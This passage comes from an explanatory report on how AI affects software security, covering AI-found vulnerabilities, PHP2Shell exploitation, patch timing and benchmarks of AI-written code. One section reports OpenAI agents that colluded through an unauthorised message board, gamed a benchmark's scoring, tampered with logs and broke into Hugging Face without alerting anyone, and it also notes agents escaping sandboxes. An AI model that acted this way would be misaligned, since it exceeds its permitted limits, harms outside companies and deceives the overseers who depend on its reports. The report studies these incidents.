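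If horizons double every 4.7 months, an open model with that lag can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model can. The difference may be larger for exploits, since Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at building them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so with the same lag, an equally capable open model would have appeared between August and November. The lag could be longer after such a large jump.

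Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year. That is too short for many open-source projects. By November, maintainers had patched fewer than half of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May.

### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, or 0.45%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. The rate may be low because many of the flaws are of little use to attackers, as curl's maintainers found with most of the reports they received, but there are other possible explanations.

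One possible explanation for the low exploitation rate is that defenders found the flaws first. Anthropic reports flaws privately, so a patch is often ready by the time the CVE appears, and attackers have less reason to build an exploit. If so, the rate is low because the defence worked, and the same flaws could have done serious damage if attackers had found them first.

Attackers may also take months to use a flaw. A Linux flaw called Fragnesia became public in May 2026, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA didn't add it to its catalogue of exploited flaws until 28 October. Anyone who checked the catalogue in September would have counted Fragnesia as unused. Many of Anthropic's CVEs are newer than Fragnesia.

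The count also leaves out break-ins that nobody has noticed or traced to a particular flaw. VulnCheck notes that only 19.4% of Anthropic's findings are public, so an attacker who independently found one of the other 30,617 could use it without affecting the count.

A fairer test would compare these CVEs with flaws of the same age and severity that people found in similar programs. If attackers used the AI-found flaws much less often, that would be good evidence that models tend to find flaws of little practical value.

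### Less time between patch and attack

A patch narrows an attacker's search from the whole program to the lines the vendor changed, and a hint may narrow it to a single component. Skilled people used to take so long to turn that information into an exploit that many users had already installed the update. A model can read the change in minutes, and an attacker can run many copies of the model at once.

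The table gives the share of machines still open to attack when an exploit is ready, if owners patch half of the unpatched machines in each period.

| Time for owners to patch half of the remaining machines | Exploit ready after 30 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12.5% | 62% | 93% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 0.8% | 50% |

Among the owners who patch slowest, an attacker who can strike after a day instead of a month finds more than seven times as many vulnerable machines. Even if these owners patched ten times as fast, half of their machines would still be vulnerable after one day. To do better, vendors have to protect some users before publishing the patch, as happened with PHP.

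### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Researchers used AI to search the code of PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. This year, the security firm Calif built working exploits with AI's help. Bugs that maintainers set aside as harmless because attackers can't exploit them can become exploitable as models improve.

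The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October. Whittaker says the flaws mostly stayed secret, but some attackers knew early. Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a leak before the public release and a first suspicious request to its decoy servers about 16 hours before it. Whittaker thinks the earliest attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

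Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale exploitation attempts began soon after the release. Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted.

By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cites a laboratory in Delft whose decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed, but on a decoy server he had set up to be easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European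 government agency.

A few days later, the Israeli security firm Dream disclosed that a suspected Chinese group had used the flaws to break into firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) puts the number at 24, including two in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts it at 25, including three in that network. The break-ins happened at least two days before the reports that no real breach was known, so the lack of reported attacks in the first week was poor evidence that there were none.

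Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' system, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that the group used AI, but it doesn't show how much difference AI made. A group this skilled might have succeeded without it, though more slowly.

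The attackers were also selective. They identified about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed the list to 240 and broke into 24 of those. On all but two, they only left themselves a way back in. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) gives 22.6 million systems as potentially affected, so the attackers breached about one in a million. But Dream thinks the attackers probably still have access to the government-affiliated organisation's internal network, so the number of breached machines is a poor measure of the damage.

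Attacks didn't spread further partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and most attacks had to be adapted to their target. In late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria found that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. The largest hosts had also patched early, and by 30 October nobody had reported a compromised WordPress site (the most common kind of PHP site). The alarm may also have helped, and Sanabria hoped it had got security teams the support they needed to patch quickly. Because all of this happened at once, we can't tell from the PHP case whether the shutdowns were necessary.

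Mass attacks were still possible. The security company Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked against ordinary server settings. AI could also weaken the protection that came from the variety of targets. If adapting an exploit takes an expert two weeks, attackers will do it only for the most valuable products, but an agent that can do it in a day would let them cover fourteen products in the same time.

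### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. They did this to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

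Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, which makes the report easier to assess than METR's later one on Anthropic.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed test environment), communicated through an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

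The agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their task, but most continued. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another cited "huge ethical risks" and did not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems, but it kept using its access to them. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

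The incident is better evidence of what models can do than AISI's simulations, because Hugging Face is a real company. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because few of them could run hundreds of copies of an unreleased model for days. It also shows that keeping a model private, which stops outsiders from misusing it, doesn't prevent the developer's own tests from causing harm if the agents can reach the internet.

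Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also escaped sandboxes to cheat. Anthropic has since reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

### What decides the balance

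Defenders can gain more than attackers if they get good models first and protect users before a flaw becomes public. Suppose that hosts serving 80% of a program's users install a fix before its public release. Only 20% of users are then exposed, even if attackers have an exploit on the first day. If all patching instead began at the public release and attackers needed one day to build an exploit, owners would have to patch half of the remaining machines about every ten hours to get the same result. But early warning depends on keeping the flaw secret, which gets harder as more attackers can find it themselves.

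Defenders also need people to coordinate the work of fixing bugs. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Better models will help attackers more than defenders if projects like this can't patch the bugs the models find.

Attackers have the clearest advantage with old systems. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* that the breached firewalls appear to have been running outdated software. OffSeq lists fixes for PHP versions back to 7.4, but the flaws go back to version 5.4.0. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and office equipment. He considers these low risk as long as they aren't exposed to untrusted networks, but many owners may not know that their devices contain PHP.

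If only 1% of the 22.6 million potentially affected systems never received a patch, 226,000 would stay open to attack. AI makes it easier to find such systems and adapt an exploit to each kind. Faster patching doesn't protect devices that no longer receive updates, so their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

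## Is code written by AI safer or less safe?

The number of flaws in the world's software also depends on how many new ones coding agents add. An agent's code can pass every test and still have a security flaw, because tests mostly check that a program does what it should and rarely check for behavior that would make it insecure.

Suppose an agent builds a web page that shows customers their own records, and the address of customer 1041's page ends in 1041. The page passes a test that logs in as that customer, requests record 1041 and checks that it appears. But if the customer changes the number to 1042, the page may show another person's record. A single line of code that checks who owns the record would prevent this, and a security test would check that customer 1041 can't open record 1042. If the user asked only for a page that shows records, the agent may not write either the ownership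 check or the security test.

### Scoring function and security separately

Some benchmarks therefore test both whether code works and whether it is secure. BaxBench, from 2025, has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application, which the benchmark then attacks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and tests current models, notes that the attacks originally succeeded on about half of each model's working programs. At most about half of any model's programs were therefore both working and secure. In October 2026, the three closed models that Kadam tested wrote working and secure programs 56% to 59% of the time.

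Agents do worse when they add features to existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed each feature and had an agent write it again from a description that did not mention the risk. In one task, the agent wrote a password check that worked but responded faster for some accounts than for nonexistent usernames. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames were real.

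Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. The company sells a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits if their code looks unsafe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages, into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Five of the six models tested produced working code on about 90% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1%.

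| Benchmark and model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2 |
| Endor Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7 |
| Endor Labs, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 |
| The same, with a reminder about security | 87.6% | 46.2% | 41.4 |

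The two models in the Endor Labs rows used the same code editor, Cursor, and produced working code equally often, but one produced secure code more than twice as often. Scores for working code are therefore a poor guide to security when the top models' scores are close.

Across a wider range of models, those that code better do tend to write more secure code. Kadam compared 13 models and found a correlation of 0.97 between their performance in programming contests and how often they wrote secure code on BaxBench. On SusVibes, the gap for the leading models was 38 to 44 points. By contrast, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that the share of generated code passing its security tests had stayed at about 55%. Veracode sells security tools, and its update covers models from before the spring. Kadam's sample includes both newer models and much weaker ones, which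 makes a trend easier to see.

### Which flaws agents miss

Wu and colleagues found that agents' success varied widely by kind of flaw. Agents wrote code that was both working and secure on 34% of tasks that involved memory safety, where the defence is often a check that data fits in the space set aside for it. The figure was 18% for access control, the kind of rule missing from the customer-records page, and below 1% for tasks in which the code had to withhold sensitive information. A careful programmer adds a size check without being asked, but often can't tell from the code alone who is allowed to see what.

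In another task, the agent had to write code to import an archive of settings. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it used a file reader that runs instructions hidden in the uploaded file, a danger that Kimi K3's own checks didn't cover. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

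Agents also copy security flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two versions of each of 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to write the same missing code in both versions, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of secure results was 35 percentage points lower on average in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

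The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. The share of results that both worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure applications alongside than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. So the safety of an agent's code may depend on how well the project has been maintained, and repairing an old flaw can also prevent new ones.

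### Reminders, training and review

Simply asking for secure code now helps a good deal. Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence request for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" to every task. The share of results that were both working and secure rose by 16 to 22 points for three of the four models they retested, and the code worked about as often as before. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained only one point. The added sentence did little to make models follow rules that the task didn't state, such as which data to withhold.

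Security reminders had been less useful in 2025. Zhao and colleagues' main SusVibes test already included a general reminder. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid raised its secure score only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share of working code fell slightly. Having the agent identify the likely risks itself gave a similar secure score but lowered the share of working code by seven percentage points. Newer models may follow such advice better, although the tasks also differed.

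Training can make agents consider security without a reminder. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that write insecure code usually fail to plan or test for security needs that the request doesn't mention. It trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to plan and test for these needs. For types of weakness absent from its training, the model's secure score rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 7.1 on BaxBench. These gains would close only part of the gaps in the table.

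A separate review step looks more promising. When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own flawed code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time. They often knew enough to avoid the flaw but had not used that knowledge while writing. Because the agents reviewed only flawed code, the test didn't measure how many false alarms they would raise on sound code.

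A reviewer also needs a definite goal. Kadam cites an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote ten secure programs to improve them, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. That model is old, but the result is a reason to rerun security tests after every rewrite.

### Would people have done better?

These scores don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code has a flaw. The tasks in SusVibes, and most of those that Wu and colleagues used, come from places where human programmers had made a security mistake, so the original programmers would score zero for security on them. An agent that scores 25% has avoided a quarter of those mistakes, but the benchmarks leave out the places where people wrote safe code and an agent might not.

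As with SWE-bench Verified, models may also remember the original code. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the published version, including its vulnerability. Remembering that version could make an agent look less safe than it would be on new software, while remembering the repaired version could make it look safer.

Studies comparing code written with and without AI give mixed results. Kadam describes a study in which people who used an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who worked without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But in a newer study of proposed changes on GitHub, agents' code was less likely than comparable human code to contain a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. The odds ratio was 0.63, so if 40% of the human changes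 contained a smell, about 30% of the agents' changes would.

That is the best evidence here that agents can be safer than people, because it compares similar work by both. But a smell is only a warning sign, and many serious flaws have none. A tool that searches for suspicious patterns would miss the absent ownership check on the customer-records page, because the code looks ordinary.

### Tracing flaws in released software

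A better comparison would count CVEs caused by AI-written code. To trace one, a researcher starts with the patch, searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, and checks whether an agent wrote that change. Some agents, including Claude Code, can list themselves as co-author of a change.

This method misses many cases because code from autocomplete or a chatbot usually carries no such label, and developers can remove the labels that agents add. It can also attribute a flaw to the wrong author, since a person may have edited an agent's change before submitting it. In one study that Kadam cites, people had introduced most of the leaked passwords and keys in changes made with agents' help. A missing check is also hard to trace, because the patch that fixes it only adds lines, so researchers have no faulty line whose author they can look up.

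Even a perfect count of CVEs from AI-written code would have to be compared with how much code agents write. According to Sun and colleagues, Google says that agents generate 75% of its new code. If agents at such a company caused 60% of new flaws, they would still introduce only half as many per line as human programmers. The number of CVEs from AI-written code could therefore rise just because agents are writing more of the world's software.

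Surveys measure opinions inside companies rather than flaws in code. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, 58% of whom said that security review can't keep up with how fast their teams ship code. The head of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, wrote the article.

The survey also points to a risk that doesn't show up in tests of an agent's own code. Sixty percent of respondents said that AI tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, while 16% said the opposite. Each component can contain flaws that neither the agent nor the developer wrote, and someone has to keep it up to date. Only 44% of respondents felt prepared for a high volume of component updates.

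### More code with fewer flaws per line

Suppose a company's programmers introduce 100 vulnerabilities a year. With AI, the company writes twice as much code, and each line is 30% less likely to contain a flaw. The total is

100 × 2 × 0.7 = 140

New flaws rise by 40%, even though the code has fewer flaws per line. The rate per line would have to fall by half to keep the total at 100. If output grew eightfold, as output per engineer did at Anthropic, the rate would have to fall by 87.5%.

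Counting flaws per line can also make AI look safer than it is. If an agent writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same feature, 30% fewer flaws per line still means 26% more flaws in that feature. But many extra lines never reach users. Safety depends on the number of flaws in software that people run, weighted by how much harm each could do.

Extra review before release can offset an increase in flaws. To bring 140 new flaws back down to 100, a company needs a check that catches 29% of them. If the check caught 70%, as in the test by Sun and colleagues, 42 would remain. This assumes the check works as well on other kinds of flaw and developers repair everything it finds.

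### Preventing flaws before release

Code written by AI could be safer if AI also reviews it. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) argues that language models can review code at a speed and scale no human team can match. Different models tend to miss different flaws. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code on 44% of tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. A second model might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but no model succeeded on the remaining 56%.

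Developers still need a reliable way to tell whether code is secure. Kadam compared 29 methods for making generated code safer with simply generating several versions and keeping the best. Twenty-three methods produced fewer warnings from an automatic detector, but only six produced more code that was both working and secure. Kadam recommends using security tests or trial attacks, rather than warning counts alone, to decide whether code is ready to release.

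Another approach is to use programming languages that rule out some flaws. In C and C++, a program can read or write beyond the memory set aside for its data, and attackers can often use such errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of them. Google has reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because it wrote new code in memory-safe languages. If AI makes it easy to translate old programs into these languages, owners could also remove many existing memory errors.

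But a safer programming language doesn't prevent flaws such as a missing check on who owns the data. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, only 10% to 18% of results in Java, Go and PHP were both working and secure, compared with 30% in C. The C tasks mostly involved memory errors, which models avoid more often than other flaws, while tasks in the other languages involved more access rules and hostile inputs. Switching to a safer language would therefore remove memory errors, which are dangerous, but leave the kinds of flaws that agents most often miss.

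Machine-checked proofs can cover more than tests, which try only particular inputs. A proof shows that a program follows a written rule for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. The best-known example is for seL4, the core of a small operating system. Its first proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, which is far too much work for most software. Coding agents could reduce that work, because writing a proof is a checkable task.

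People would still have to state the right rules. A proof that the records page always returns the record a customer requests would be correct even if the page let customers see each other's records. The developer would need to add the rule that customers may see only their own.
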